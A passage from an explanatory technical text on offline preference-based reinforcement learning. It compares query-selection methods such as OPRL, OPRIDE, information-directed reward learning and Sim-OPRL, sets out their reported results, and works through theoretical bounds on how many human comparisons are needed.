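A fixed dataset limits which clips a person can compare, but the final policy can still do things that none of the clips show. For example, the robot from the first section learned to circle an open maze anticlockwise from one researcher's answers to the queries.

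The method works because the reward model turns labels on whole clips into rewards for single steps. When the person prefers a clip that moves left along the top of the maze to one that moves right, the model learns to assign higher rewards to leftward motion there. Other comparisons do the same for downward motion on the left side, rightward motion along the bottom and upward motion on the right. The model can learn this because the robot's state consists of its position and velocity. Position alone would not be enough, because robots circling in either direction pass through the same points.

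The offline algorithm then combines these pieces, which researchers call *stitching*. Suppose one recorded trip runs up the right side and ends in the top corner, while another starts near that corner and runs left along the top. Near the corner, some recorded actions lead left and others lead back down. The actions that lead left are followed by higher predicted rewards, so AWR gives them more weight. The learned policy depends only on the current state, so it can reach the corner by imitating the first trip and leave it by imitating the second. Doing this at each corner produces a full circuit, which the policy can repeat indefinitely.

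Stitching works only if each piece of the desired behaviour appears somewhere in the recordings and the recordings overlap, so that one piece starts in roughly the state where another ends. If every recorded trip ran clockwise, the algorithm would have no anticlockwise motion to show the person and no pieces to build it from.

Where these conditions hold, even random trajectories can be useful. Shin and colleagues generated 1,000 of them for a cart with a hinged pole, each 200 steps long. On average, the pole was balanced with the cart in view for 23 steps per trajectory. A policy trained from preferences for balancing increased this to 111 steps. When the preferences favoured spinning the pole anticlockwise, a policy trained on the same trajectories did so for 190 steps, compared with 72 in the data. In a maze with a forbidden region, 25 chosen queries were enough to train a policy that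 reached the goal by a longer route around the region.

### How much does careful selection save?

Shin and colleagues compared OPRL's selection rules with random queries on simulated tasks, using a synthetic labeller that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. The table shows five of the tasks, scored so that 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches a policy trained on the true rewards.

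| Task | Random queries | Disagreement | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D-Umaze (steering a ball through a small maze) | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 |
| Maze2D-Medium (a larger maze) | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 |
| HalfCheetah (running, from random recordings) | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 |
| Flow-Merge (directing traffic where roads merge) | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 |
| Kitchen-Complete (moving kitchen objects) | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 |

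On the small maze, the researchers report that disagreement came close to the result with true rewards after 15 queries, but the caption to the scores gives five rounds of chosen queries, which would make ten queries in total. Disagreement beat random queries on four of these five tasks and lost clearly on Flow-Merge, although the researchers write in their discussion that it won on all five. Information gain beat random queries on three. Dropout was a poor substitute for an ensemble. With dropout, the two rules did worse than random queries in nine of the ten comparisons across the five tasks.

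Each score is an average over only three runs, and the differences between scores depend heavily on how the runs are averaged. When Shin and colleagues used an average that gives less weight to the highest and lowest runs, the gap between disagreement and random queries shrank from 15 points to 7 on the small maze and from 15 points to less than one on the larger maze. This suggests that much of the apparent advantage of disagreement queries came from one or two bad runs with random queries.

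The ranking also depends on how the policy learns. The researchers repeated the experiment with *conservative Q-learning*, an offline algorithm that gives low value estimates to actions outside the recordings. On the small maze, disagreement scored 54.8, random queries 87.0 and information gain 100.4. On the larger maze, information gain scored 115.4 and neither of the others passed 42. The AWR results would therefore have been a poor basis for choosing a selection rule for this algorithm.

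Choosing queries by disagreement also requires enough initial labels. On HalfCheetah, its advantage over random queries was largest when training began with 50 random pairs and smaller with 25 or 100. Shin and colleagues suggest that 25 labels were too few for disagreement between models to be informative, and that 100 were enough to train a good reward model without careful selection. If so, disagreement helps most with an intermediate number of initial labels, and that number varies by task.

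Two later studies are consistent with this. Pace and colleagues counted how many queries OPRL needed to come within 20 points of the best policy on a 100-point scale, averaged over six runs. Choosing the pair on which any two reward models differed most in their predicted probabilities took 66 queries instead of 105 in a grid world, 53 instead of 92 in a set of connected rooms, and 71 instead of 108 on HalfCheetah, or 34% to 42% fewer. On the simplest problem, it took 30 instead of 32.

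Yang and colleagues allowed only ten queries per robot-arm task and found almost no benefit from choosing them by disagreement. With the rest of the method unchanged, disagreement scored 56.8 on average and random queries scored 58.1. Disagreement did better on three of the seven tasks and worse on four. The online evidence is also mixed. *PEBBLE* learned a four-legged walking task better with disagreement than with random queries, but Christiano and colleagues found that their version of the disagreement rule worsened performance on some tasks.

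A better reward model does not always lead to a better policy, so too few labels cannot be the whole explanation. On Flow-Merge, after ten rounds of queries, reward models trained on queries chosen by disagreement predicted 88.1% of unseen comparisons correctly, against 84.1% with random queries, but the resulting policy was worse. On the small maze after five rounds, both kinds of reward model were about 82% accurate, but the policies differed by 15 points. Accuracy on unseen pairs counts a comparison between two clips of poor behaviour as much as one between two clips of excellent behaviour, while a policy depends mostly on how the reward model ranks the best behaviour. Yang and colleagues blame disagreement's poor results on this mismatch, since the rule can select queries about behaviour that no good policy would show. They instead choose pairs by what the answers would reveal about the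 best policy.

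## Should a comparison target the reward or the best policy?

Several research groups, including Yang and colleagues, choose comparisons by how much the answers would help find the best policy. In most of their experiments, this takes fewer answers than trying to improve the reward model everywhere, and the reduction seems largest when good behaviour is rare in the recordings.

### Which errors in the reward matter

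Suppose the labels so far leave no doubt that the robot arm should carry the cup and not throw it. The reward models may still disagree strongly about whether throwing it at the wall is worse than at the floor, and a rule that selects queries by disagreement would choose that comparison. The answer would improve the reward model but leave the policy unchanged. A query about whether to carry the cup around the left or the right side of the table might change what the arm does.

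Yang and colleagues' OPRIDE paper illustrates the same point with four actions. Two of them end the task immediately, with unknown rewards between −1 and 1. The other two give a known reward of zero and lead to states with high returns. If that later return is 10, no good policy ends the task immediately, because doing so earns at most 1. But only the two actions that end the task have uncertain immediate rewards, so a rule that targets the reward would compare them with each other.

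The example depends on knowing that the unknown rewards cannot exceed 1. If they could be as high as 20, one of those actions might be the best, and it would be worth querying. Accurate reward estimates for poor behaviour are unnecessary only once there is good reason to believe the behaviour is poor. A selection rule therefore has to track which policies could still be the best.

### Asking about the difference between two policies

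*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) turned this argument into a selection rule. Its example is a robot that collects food for a person whose tastes it doesn't know. The robot can make only four moves on a small grid that contains a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn, and it can ask the person to rate any item. Only two routes could be the best. Both include the cherry and neither includes the pear, so the choice depends on the apple and the corn. Under a rule meant to learn every rating equally well, the robot asks about all four items, although it needs to ask only about the apple and the corn.

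The general form of the argument follows from how a policy's expected return breaks down. If f_A(s) is the expected number of times that policy A visits state s, with later visits discounted, and r(s) is the reward there, then the return of A is the sum of f_A(s) × r(s) over all states. The difference between two policies is therefore

G(A) − G(B) = Σ [f_A(s) − f_B(s)] × r(s).

If both policies visit a state equally often, its reward cancels out, however uncertain it is.

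In the food example, suppose that one route includes the apple and the other the corn, that the ratings are independent, each with a variance of 1, and that the person answers exactly. The difference between the two returns then has a variance of 2. Asking about the apple reduces it to 1, and also asking about the corn reduces it to 0. Asking about the cherry would halve the variance of each route's return, but the variance of the difference would stay at 2 because the answer shifts both returns by the same amount. If the robot could ask the person to compare the apple with the corn, one answer would settle the choice.

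The method of Lindner and colleagues repeats four steps:

1. Draw several reward functions that are plausible given the answers so far, and compute a good policy for each. These are the candidate policies.
2. Find the two candidates whose difference in return is most uncertain.
3. Ask the question with the largest information gain about that difference.
4. Update the reward model with the answer.

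Lindner and colleagues give two reasons not to choose the question that reveals most about which policy is best. A program usually can't keep track of a probability for every possible policy, and the identity of the best policy matters little when the leading candidates are nearly equal. If two policies have returns of 100.0 and 100.1, a laboratory could use many answers to tell them apart and gain only 0.1.

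The method has to compute a policy for every sampled reward, which is slow. Lindner and colleagues reduce the work by updating the candidate policies only at intervals and starting each computation from the previous policies. They also assume that the learner can act easily and that only the answers are hard to get, so they run each policy to estimate how often it visits each state. The robot-arm laboratory has a fixed dataset and can't run the policies, so it has to estimate from recordings what each one would do.

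### The same waste in online training

Online methods can waste answers too. PEBBLE, the online method from the previous section, stores experience as the policy learns and selects pairs of clips from that store. As the policy improves, more of the stored clips show behaviour it no longer produces. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) argues that labels on such clips make the reward model more accurate in states the policy no longer visits.

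They demonstrate this with a point that moves across a square from (1, 1) to (10, 10). It can move up to one unit in each direction per step, so the fastest route takes nine steps. The learner had eight labels on five-step clips. Selecting clips at random or by disagreement tended to produce clips from parts of the square that the current policy did not visit. When the program instead drew random pairs from the most recent trajectories, the policy became much better at reaching the goal with the same number of labels. The learned reward did not match the true reward, the negative distance to the goal, but it discouraged detours more strictly.

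Hu and colleagues then tested the idea on three simulated walking and running tasks. They found that the current policy was unlikely to produce the behaviour in the clips that PEBBLE selected. Drawing clips from recent trajectories, with nothing else in PEBBLE changed, raised that likelihood and considerably improved performance. This is their best evidence for the selection rule, because their full method also trains more often on recent experience and cuts each labelled pair into many pairs of shorter clips.

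With 100 labels on a walking task, the full method scored 803 on average, compared with 389 for PEBBLE and 949 for a policy trained on the true reward. The full method also scored higher with 60 labels (672) than PEBBLE with 150 (571). On three tasks with doors and drawers, its success rate was only 5 to 7 percentage points higher than PEBBLE's, and most standard deviations were around 40 points. A program answered all the queries from the true reward, so the experiments don't show whether people would find clips from recent trajectories harder to compare.

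Hu and colleagues found that including some queries about older or stranger behaviour hurt performance. They tested this by drawing 20% or 50% of the pairs from the whole store. They argue that such queries capture good behaviour only by chance, while labels on recent behaviour reliably help the policy improve.

This remedy doesn't transfer directly to a fixed dataset, which has no recent trajectories. It also targets the current policy, while Lindner and colleagues target the policies that could be best. Online, the two targets gradually converge because each improved policy produces new clips for people to judge. The robot arm recordings don't change after each answer, so the laboratory needs another way to find the clips that matter for a good policy.

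### Choosing recorded clips by their value

OPRIDE finds those clips with *value functions*. A value function estimates, for each state, the return that good choices would bring from that state onward. For each query, Yang and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Train two reward models on resampled versions of the labels, so that they differ where the labels leave room.
2. Use each reward model to assign rewards to the recordings, and train a value function on each version with an offline algorithm.
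3. Search the recordings for the pair of clips on which the two value functions disagree most about the difference in value.
4. Ask the person to compare them, add the label and start again.

If V₁(A) is the value that the first function gives to clip A, the score of a pair is

|(V₁(A) − V₂(A)) − (V₁(B) − V₂(B))|.

Suppose clip A has a value of 10 under the first function and 4 under the second, and clip B has values of 3 and 9. The score is |(10 − 4) − (3 − 9)| = 12. A's value is 7 higher than B's under the first function and 5 lower under the second, so either answer is evidence against one of the functions. The table compares this pair with two others.

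| Values of clip A (V₁, V₂) | Values of clip B (V₁, V₂) | A's lead over B (V₁, V₂) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 4 | 3, 9 | 7, −5 | 12 |
| 10, 4 | 9, 3 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 20, 12 | 2, 10 | 18, 2 | 16 |

In the middle row, the functions differ on the value of each clip, but A is better by 1 under all of them. A comparison can't show whether both clips are worth more or less than expected, so zero is the right score.

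The bottom row shows a weakness. Both functions rank A higher, but the pair scores above the top one because the functions differ in how large a lead they give A. If those leads were differences in total reward, the Bradley-Terry model would give A a probability of at least 0.88 under either function, so the answer would probably add little information. Information gain would rank the top pair higher.

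Using values instead of rewards directs the queries towards good behaviour. In the example with four actions, both value functions would give the starting state a value of about 10, because under both, a good policy avoids the actions that end the task. The unknown rewards of those actions barely affect the values, so the rule does not select queries about them.

However, a value also includes reward expected after the clip ends. Yang and colleagues derive an error bound for an idealised version of OPRIDE by assuming that people compare whole trajectories, but in the robot experiments the labeller compares 50-step clips. If the value functions differ on a pair of clips because of an event that usually happens 100 steps later, the rule may select that pair even though neither clip shows the event. The labeller's answer will then address the difference only indirectly.

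The wait between queries also grows, because OPRIDE trains the value functions for 10,000 steps for the first query, 20,000 for the second, and so on, a total of 550,000 steps over ten queries.

### What ten queries achieved

Yang and colleagues tested OPRIDE with ten queries per task on Meta-World's simulated robot arms and on AntMaze, where a four-legged robot navigates a maze. They compared it with OPRL, which chose pairs by disagreement, and with Lindner and colleagues' information-directed reward learning. They also tested random queries with a different reward model and a penalty on uncertain rewards. The table shows average normalised returns over five runs.

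| Tasks | OPRL | Random queries with reward penalty | Information-directed | OPRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (10 tasks) | 30.4 | 25.0 | 57.0 | 65.3 |
| AntMaze (6 mazes) | 27.1 | 51.7 | 52.8 | 56.8 |

OPRIDE's printed Meta-World average is 65.3, but the ten scores above it average 67.3. The error doesn't affect the ranking. Across all 24 Meta-World tasks, the individual scores average 61.3 for OPRIDE, 52.5 for information-directed learning and 32.9 for OPRL. OPRIDE beat information-directed learning on 21 of the 24 tasks but lost to it on a basketball task, 61.4 to 82.7.

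Both methods that target the policy scored far above OPRL, which fits the argument of Lindner and colleagues. But the methods differ in more than what their queries target. OPRIDE and OPRL use different kinds of reward model, and OPRIDE lowers the discount factor where its value estimates are uncertain. OPRL also appears to have chosen seven queries at random, one for each of its networks, and only the other three by disagreement, so its score is a weak test of disagreement as a selection rule. Information-directed learning ran with its original settings, which Lindner and colleagues had developed for a learner that can act, so better tuning might narrow its gap to OPRIDE.

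The AntMaze scores also show that performance depends heavily on parts of the method other than query selection. Random queries scored within about five points of OPRIDE and almost twice as high as OPRL's partly chosen queries. OPRL scored zero on both medium-sized mazes.

The seven-task test from the previous section is cleaner because it changed only the selection rule. Disagreement averaged 56.8, slightly less than the 58.1 for random queries, while OPRIDE's rule averaged 83.5 and did best on every task. Two tasks account for almost two-thirds of OPRIDE's lead over random queries. It scored 79.0 against 13.8 on inserting a peg, and 78.5 against 28.7 on sweeping. On the other five tasks, OPRIDE averaged 85.4 and random queries 72.8. Yang and colleagues also separately compare value differences with reward differences, but their scores for reward differences are the same as those for disagreement,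 so this comparison adds no independent confirmation.

The make-up of the datasets may explain why selection made such a difference. Each Meta-World dataset had 1,000 trajectories. A noisy version of a successful policy produced 50 of them, and in the other 950 the arm usually acted at random. If every trajectory is equally likely to supply a clip, a random pair has about a 10% chance of including one from the 50 better trajectories, and ten random pairs have a 36% chance of including none. The labeller then compares only poor behaviour with poor behaviour, and the reward model has to extrapolate to successful behaviour.

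Query selection often mattered less when the recordings contained more competent behaviour. On data from a moderately skilled simulated runner, OPRIDE scored 42.4 and OPRL 41.9. On one kitchen task, random queries with a reward penalty scored 51.1 and OPRIDE 38.7. The robot-arm laboratory's recordings show varying skill, so it could fall anywhere between these cases.

Ten queries were also too few for some tasks. OPRIDE's score for hammering a nail rose from 50.3 with ten queries to 75.9 with twenty, but only to 79.9 with a hundred. Its scores for pushing an object were 50.9, 76.8 and 84.0 with the same budgets. Its score for taking apart an assembled object was only 38.3 even with a hundred queries. More queries may not help much if the recordings rarely show the task done well.

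All those labels came from a program. In another experiment, with five Atari games, 15 people with gaming experience each compared 50 pairs per game. OPRIDE scored highest in every game, with 257 in Breakout against 154 for information-directed learning and 126 for OPRL. The description covers only pairs that OPRIDE selected, so it isn't clear which labels the other methods used or how much of the difference came from selection. The experiment shows that OPRIDE can learn from people's answers, but the 15 people gave 750 answers per game, compared with ten in the robot experiments.

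### Showing people what a policy might do

If two candidate policies would carry the cup along routes that no single recording shows in full, no recorded pair compares them directly, so OPRIDE can't ask about them. The simulated clips of Pace and colleagues can show such routes. Their method, Sim-OPRL, runs the candidates in the learned simulator. For the robot arm, it would work as follows:

1. Train several neural networks on the recordings to predict the next state from the current state and action. Together they form the simulator, and they disagree where the recordings are too sparse to support a prediction.
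2. Fit several reward models to the labels so far.
3. For each reward model, compute the policy that does best in the simulator, with a penalty on steps where the simulator's networks disagree. These policies are the candidates.
4. Run the candidates in the simulator. From different candidates, take the two trajectories for which the reward models' predicted preferences differ most, and ask a person to compare them.
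5. When the query budget runs out, train the final policy in the simulator, with penalties for both uncertain dynamics and uncertain rewards.

The method is optimistic about rewards while queries remain. A policy becomes a candidate if it is the best under any plausible reward model, even if it scores poorly under most of the others. For example, a fast route with a little spilling may score best under one reward model and a slow route without any under another, and a person can compare the two. The method is pessimistic about dynamics throughout, because labels can be used to correct a mistaken reward but contain no information about how the arm moves in postures missing from the dataset. After the last label, the reward can no longer be corrected either, so the method is pessimistic about both when it chooses the final policy.

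The table shows how many labels each method needed to come within 20 points of the best policy, the target from the previous section. The OPRL figures are for chosen rather than random pairs. The right-hand column is for an online method that runs its candidates in the real environment.

| Task | OPRL (recorded clips) | Sim-OPRL (simulated clips) | Online method (real interaction) |
|---|---|---|---|
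| Star (a small test problem) | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Grid world | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Connected rooms | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| HalfCheetah (simulated runner) | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Sepsis simulation | 642 | 225 | 75 |

Sim-OPRL needed 23% to 30% fewer labels than OPRL on the grid world, the connected rooms and HalfCheetah, 65% fewer on the sepsis simulation, and 87% fewer on the star problem. The two methods' 95% confidence intervals do not overlap on any of the five tasks. At one minute per comparison, a clinician would need under four hours to provide the sepsis labels for Sim-OPRL and almost eleven for OPRL.

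The online method needed only 75 labels on sepsis, partly because of better comparisons and partly because acting in the environment gave it extra data about the dynamics, which improved its simulator. A hospital could not safely reduce the number of labels this way, because it would have to try unproven treatment policies on patients.

Unlike OPRL, Sim-OPRL targets the policy and can construct clips that nobody recorded. The experiments don't show how much each change contributes. OPRIDE's results suggest that targeting the policy can help even with recorded clips alone, but neither study compares OPRIDE with Sim-OPRL.

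### When recorded clips would be better

A recorded clip shows something that really happened, while a simulated one may show a cup passing through a shelf or staying upright when the arm would have spilled it. A poor simulator can waste answers because people may be unable to judge the clip, as often happened with false images in the Car Racing study, or may answer correctly about states that the real arm can never reach. Also, if the simulator wrongly predicts that fast turns don't spill the cup, several candidates may use fast turns, and the person will be comparing routes that would all fail in practice.

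Pace and colleagues do not report a case in which simulated clips needed more labels than recorded ones, but on the star problem, both Sim-OPRL and OPRL needed many more labels when there were fewer recordings. Both methods train their final policy in the learned simulator, so a poor simulator harms the policy whether the clips are simulated or recorded. In the theoretical analysis, the number of labels depends on the distance between the target and the best result that the recordings allow. If the target is a policy within 20 points of the best one, and poor dynamics alone raise the unavoidable gap from 10 points to 15, the number of labels roughly quadruples.

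This shared dependence may hide a case where recorded clips would do better. OPRIDE trains its policy directly on the recordings, without a simulator. If a laboratory did the same but generated its clips with a poor simulator, the errors would affect only the queries, and recorded clips would probably be the safer choice. The laboratory could test the simulator in advance by holding back some recordings, running the simulator from the same states with the same actions, and measuring how far the simulated clips drift from the real ones. The program that answers queries in these experiments can't replace that test, because it can score an impossible clip as easily as a real one.

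The quality of the recordings matters as well as their number. Pace and colleagues found that both methods needed fewer labels when the recorded behaviour was close to optimal. The exception was when all the recordings came from the optimal policy, because the clips were then too similar to learn much about the reward from comparing them. A laboratory that records only its best demonstrations might therefore have good data about the dynamics but clips that are poorly suited to queries.

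### Mistakes that every candidate shares

A rule that targets the best policy relies on the reward models to identify the candidates. Suppose every reward model overestimates the reward for tilting the cup near the shelf because no label has covered that posture. Every candidate policy will then tilt the cup, and comparing two tilted cups can't reveal the error. Choosing queries by disagreement also misses it, because the models agree, but random queries have some chance of comparing a tilted cup with an upright one. OPRIDE may be especially vulnerable to such shared errors because it uses only two reward models, which start from very few labels.

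Hu and colleagues found that wider queries waste labels, but this is weaker evidence here because online training can bring such faults into later clips, where a person can correct them. A laboratory with a fixed dataset could compare ordinary recordings with what its current best policy would do. A few such queries would use part of the budget but could reveal a fault that all the candidates share.

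A reward learned mainly where the current candidate policies differ may also be less useful later. Lindner and colleagues note that policies tend to transfer poorly between environments, and cite earlier work arguing that rewards are a more robust description of what people want. If the laboratory later gives the arm a new gripper or moves the shelf, the best policy may pass through states that nobody compared because earlier candidates avoided them or visited them equally often. This gap does not matter for a single task with a fixed arm. If the laboratory plans to reuse the reward, it may need fewer labels overall if it asks about a wider range of behaviour from the start.

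## How many comparisons does theory say are needed?

Theory doesn't yet predict how many comparisons a laboratory will need. It shows how the number changes with the target, the quality of the recordings and the way people answer, and in some cases no number of labels is enough.

### Two sources of error

A learned policy can fall short because the recordings don't show clearly what each action leads to, or because the labels don't show clearly what the person wants. Most of the proofs bound these two errors separately. In simplified form,

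suboptimality ≤ a/√N_o + b/√N_p,

where N_o is the number of recorded steps, N_p is the number of labels, and a and b depend on the task and the method. The *data gap*, a/√N_o, limits the shortfall that would remain if the laboratory knew the true reward. The *label gap*, b/√N_p, limits what ignorance of the reward adds. The square roots appear because the error of an average of n noisy observations shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Halving the label gap takes four times as many labels, and no number of labels reduces the data gap.

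### A guarantee under partial coverage

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied a fixed set of labelled pairs of whole trajectories, drawn at random. They first assume that the dynamics are known, so that only the label gap remains. Their method has three steps:

1. Find the reward under which the labels are most probable, and keep every other reward that explains the labels almost as well.
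2. For each policy, find the kept reward that gives it the smallest lead over some reference behaviour.
3. Choose the policy whose smallest lead is largest.

The method uses leads over a reference because labels give information only about differences in reward. If the reference is the recorded behaviour, the chosen policy will, with high probability, do at least as well as the recordings on average.

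For any target policy, including the best one, Zhan and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the learned policy falls short of it by at most

C_r × κ × √(c × L / N_p).

Here c is a constant that the proof does not specify. L is roughly the logarithm of the ratio of the number of distinguishable candidate rewards to δ, the permitted chance of failure. If the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, L grows roughly in proportion to d. The factor κ, explained in a later example, depends on how predictable the answers can become.

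C_r measures coverage. For each candidate reward, the numerator is its error in predicting the target policy's lead over the reference, and the denominator is its root-mean-square error in predicting the differences between labelled trajectories. C_r is the largest of these ratios, or zero if all are negative. If a candidate reward has an error of 0.1 on the labelled pairs and 0.3 on the target policy's lead, C_r is at least 3. The number of labels needed grows with the square of C_r, so a value of 3 requires nine times as many labels as a value of 1.

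The recordings need to cover only the target policy, and can omit any behaviour that neither it nor the reference involves. This result extends the guarantee for pessimism with known rewards to rewards learned from labels. But the search in steps 2 and 3 is computationally hard in general, and Zhan and colleagues only sketch a practical approximation.

### Why covering every step is not enough

When rewards are known, it is enough for the recordings to contain each state and action that a good policy would meet, even if they occur in different trajectories. Zhan and colleagues prove that learning from labels on whole trajectories can require more of the recordings, using a construction that is easy to adapt to the robot arm.

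Suppose the arm carries a cup in two stages, each either slow or fast. In half the recordings the first stage is slow and the second is fast, and in the other half the order is reversed. The laboratory doesn't know whether the person gives one point for each slow stage or one for each fast stage.

| Trajectory | In the recordings? | Return if slow is better | Return if fast is better |
|---|---|---|---|
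| Slow, then fast | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Fast, then slow | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Slow, then slow | No | 2 | 0 |
| Fast, then fast | No | 0 | 2 |

Every step of the best policy appears in half the recordings, so the per-step coverage ratio is only 2. But under either reward, the recorded trajectories all have equal returns, so the person is equally likely to prefer either one in a pair. The laboratory therefore can't learn which reward is correct from any number of labels, however it selects the pairs, and whatever policy it chooses will fall at least one point short of the best under one of the two rewards. In the formula, the denominator of C_r is zero, so C_r is infinite.

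The laboratory could avoid this problem by cutting each trajectory in two and asking the person to compare a slow stage with a fast one. This is an argument for short segments, which most practical methods use. But the same problem can recur within a segment if two features of behaviour always appear together or always trade off.

When the candidate rewards can be any function of a trajectory, C_r can be as large as the square root of the per-trajectory coverage ratio. To get this ratio, divide each trajectory's probability under the target policy by its probability in the dataset, and take the largest result. The ratio can grow exponentially with trajectory length. If the target policy always takes one action and the dataset takes it half the time, independently at each of 50 steps, the per-step ratio is 2 and the per-trajectory ratio is 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. Zhan and colleagues state that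 exponential growth is possible, although the example in their proof has an infinite ratio. Simpler reward models can avoid this growth because a reward learned from one set of trajectories carries over to others.

A further lower bound shows that some dependence on trajectory coverage is unavoidable when pairs are drawn at random. If the per-trajectory ratio can be as large as C, there are problems on which every method using random pairs needs at least a constant times (C − 1)/ε² labels to reach a gap of ε, for small enough ε. In the proof, the best trajectory makes up 1/C of the recordings, so random pairs seldom include it. An active method could save many labels on these problems by including the rare trajectory in every comparison.

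### Why predictable answers make the bound worse

The factor κ is 1 divided by the smallest slope of the curve that converts a difference in return into a probability of preference. With the Bradley-Terry model and a highest possible return of R,

κ = 2 + exp(R) + exp(−R).

The factor κ is about 5 when R is 1, about 150 when R is 5 and about 22,000 when R is 10. In the bound of Zhan and colleagues, the number of labels grows with κ², so raising R from 1 to 5 multiplies the number of labels by about 870 for the same target gap.

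The curve is nearly flat at large differences, so the size of a preference is very hard to measure there. In the earlier example, it took about 35 votes on a single pair to tell a gap of 1 from a gap of 2. By the same calculation, telling a gap of 10 from a gap of 11 would take about 220,000 votes, because the person would give the same answer almost every time with either gap.

The bound gets worse as R grows, which is odd because a larger R also means that people make fewer mistakes on clear cases, and more reliable answers shouldn't make it harder to find a good policy. This happens because the proof allows for the flattest part of the curve everywhere, even if most of the labelled pairs are close in reward. The proof also requires accurate differences in reward when a correct ranking might be enough.

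κ becomes extremely large for long tasks with a reward at every step. If each of 50 steps can earn up to one point, κ is about 5 × 10²¹. Zhan and colleagues show that comparing single actions can avoid this. The person sees one state and two possible actions, and judges which would lead to the higher return if the best policy took over afterwards. The bound then depends on the most that one action can reduce the return. If that is at most one point, κ is about 5. If the best action is also always better than the others by a fixed margin, the number of labels grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε².

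But people may find it hard to judge motor commands by what an ideal policy would do next. Recordings of a real arm also rarely contain two different actions from exactly the same state.

### Trading recordings against labels

When the dynamics are unknown, Zhan and colleagues add a data gap to their bound. It needs only per-step coverage, because a model can learn what follows each action without seeing the whole trajectory. In their setting every recording belongs to a labelled pair, so recordings and labels grow together. Pace and colleagues count the two separately, which suits a laboratory with many recordings and few labels. For comparisons of recorded trajectories, their Theorem 5.1 gives

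data gap = H × R_max × C_T × √(c_T × L_T / N_o)

label gap = 2α × κ × C_R × √(c_R × L_R / N_p).

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| H | Number of steps in a trajectory |
| R_max | Highest possible return |
| C_T | Coverage for the dynamics: how much larger a model's errors can be along the best policy's path than in the recordings |
| C_R | Coverage for the reward, which plays the same part as C_r above |
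| α | 1 for random queries, and 1 or less for queries on which the reward models differ most |
| κ | The logistic factor from the previous example |
| L_T, L_R | Logarithms that grow with the number of candidate dynamics models and rewards, and with the required confidence |
| c_T, c_R | Constants that the proof does not specify |

Longer tasks need many more recorded trajectories. If the number of steps per trajectory and the highest return both double, the data gap becomes four times as large. Returning it to its original size takes 16 times as many recorded steps, or eight times as many of these longer trajectories.

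To reach a target gap of ε, the laboratory needs enough labels to reduce the label gap to ε − ε_T, where ε_T is the data gap. The number of labels therefore grows with 1/(ε − ε_T)². If the target is 0.10, a data gap of 0.05 leaves 0.05 for the label gap. A data gap of 0.08 leaves only 0.02, which requires (0.05/0.02)² = 6.25 times as many labels. The table extends this example, with a data gap of 0.05 as the baseline and the slowly changing logarithms left out.

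| Data gap | Room left for the label gap | Recordings needed | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.08 | 6.25 | 0.39 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.39 | 6.25 |
| 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 25 |

A laboratory with a data gap of 0.08 could reduce the number of labels it needs by 84% by first making about 2.6 times as many recordings. That may be worthwhile if the arm can run overnight and the labels have to come from a specialist. The benefit diminishes as the gap shrinks, and starting from a gap of 0.05, even perfect knowledge of the dynamics would cut the labels only to a quarter. If the data gap is 0.10 or more, the formula gives no number of labels that would guarantee the target.

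### Recorded, simulated and new clips

In Theorem 5.1, only the factor α reflects the benefit of selecting carefully among recorded clips, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that α is below 1. If the bound described the experiments exactly, the savings of 34% to 42% that Pace and colleagues measured on three tasks would correspond to an α of about 0.8.

Their Theorem 6.1 covers Sim-OPRL, which shows people simulated clips of policies that might be the best. The data gap is unchanged, but the label gap becomes

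2κ × √(c_R × L_R / N_p),

without C_R or α. C_R allows for a mismatch between the behaviour that people have judged and the behaviour whose reward matters. With high probability, Sim-OPRL's candidates include the policy that the recordings would support if the true reward were known. People therefore judge the relevant behaviour directly, and the mismatch disappears. The simulator can still be wrong about the real arm, but that error belongs to the data gap, where C_T remains.

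If both bounds were exact, recorded clips would need (α × C_R)² times as many labels as simulated ones. In the five experiments described earlier, they needed 1.3 to 7.5 times as many, which corresponds to α × C_R between 1.1 and 2.7. Reward coverage can be exponentially bad in theory, but it seems to have been a modest handicap on these tasks.

Yang and colleagues prove two bounds for an idealised version of OPRIDE, which selects comparisons by differences in value. In their Theorem 4, the method chooses two policies that could be the best, runs them and asks a person to compare the resulting trajectories. This bound has no factor for reward coverage, but running the policies requires interacting with the environment. Theorem 9 uses recorded trajectories instead, and its bound includes the coverage factor.

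| Result | Trajectories that people compare | Effect of reward coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Pace and colleagues, Theorem 5.1 | Recorded | Multiplies the label gap by C_R |
| Pace and colleagues, Theorem 6.1 | Simulated | None |
| Yang and colleagues, Theorem 4 | New, from running policies | None |
| Yang and colleagues, Theorem 9 | Recorded | Adds a term that shrinks with more recordings but not with more labels |

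The label gap in both of Yang and colleagues' theorems is proportional to

√(d_E × L / (N_p × (1 − γ))),

where γ is the discount factor and L is again a logarithm that grows with the number of candidate reward functions. The *Eluder dimension*, d_E, is roughly the length of the longest series of comparisons in which each answer could still be a surprise after all the earlier ones. Theorem 4 also has κ under the square root, so the number of labels would grow with κ instead of κ². The proof as printed seems to justify only κ².

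Yang and colleagues argue that choosing queries by value requires fewer labels because the best policies' value functions often form a simpler class than the rewards do. But d_E in both theorems is the dimension of differences in return, so the bounds do not reflect this reduction.

Theorem 9 also appears to conflict with the example of the slow and fast stages. Its added term is proportional to √(C/N), where N is the size of the dataset and C is the largest ratio, over all states, of how often the best policy visits a state to how often the dataset does. In the example, every trajectory passes through the same two stages, so C is 1 and the bound shrinks towards zero as recordings and labels accumulate. Zhan and colleagues prove that no method can achieve this from those recordings. Discounting doesn't remove the conflict, because slightly reducing the reward for the earlier stage restores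 the tie. Yang and colleagues omit the proof of the added term, calling it standard. The proof probably needs coverage of whole trajectories or some further assumption about the reward.

### Demonstrations before comparisons

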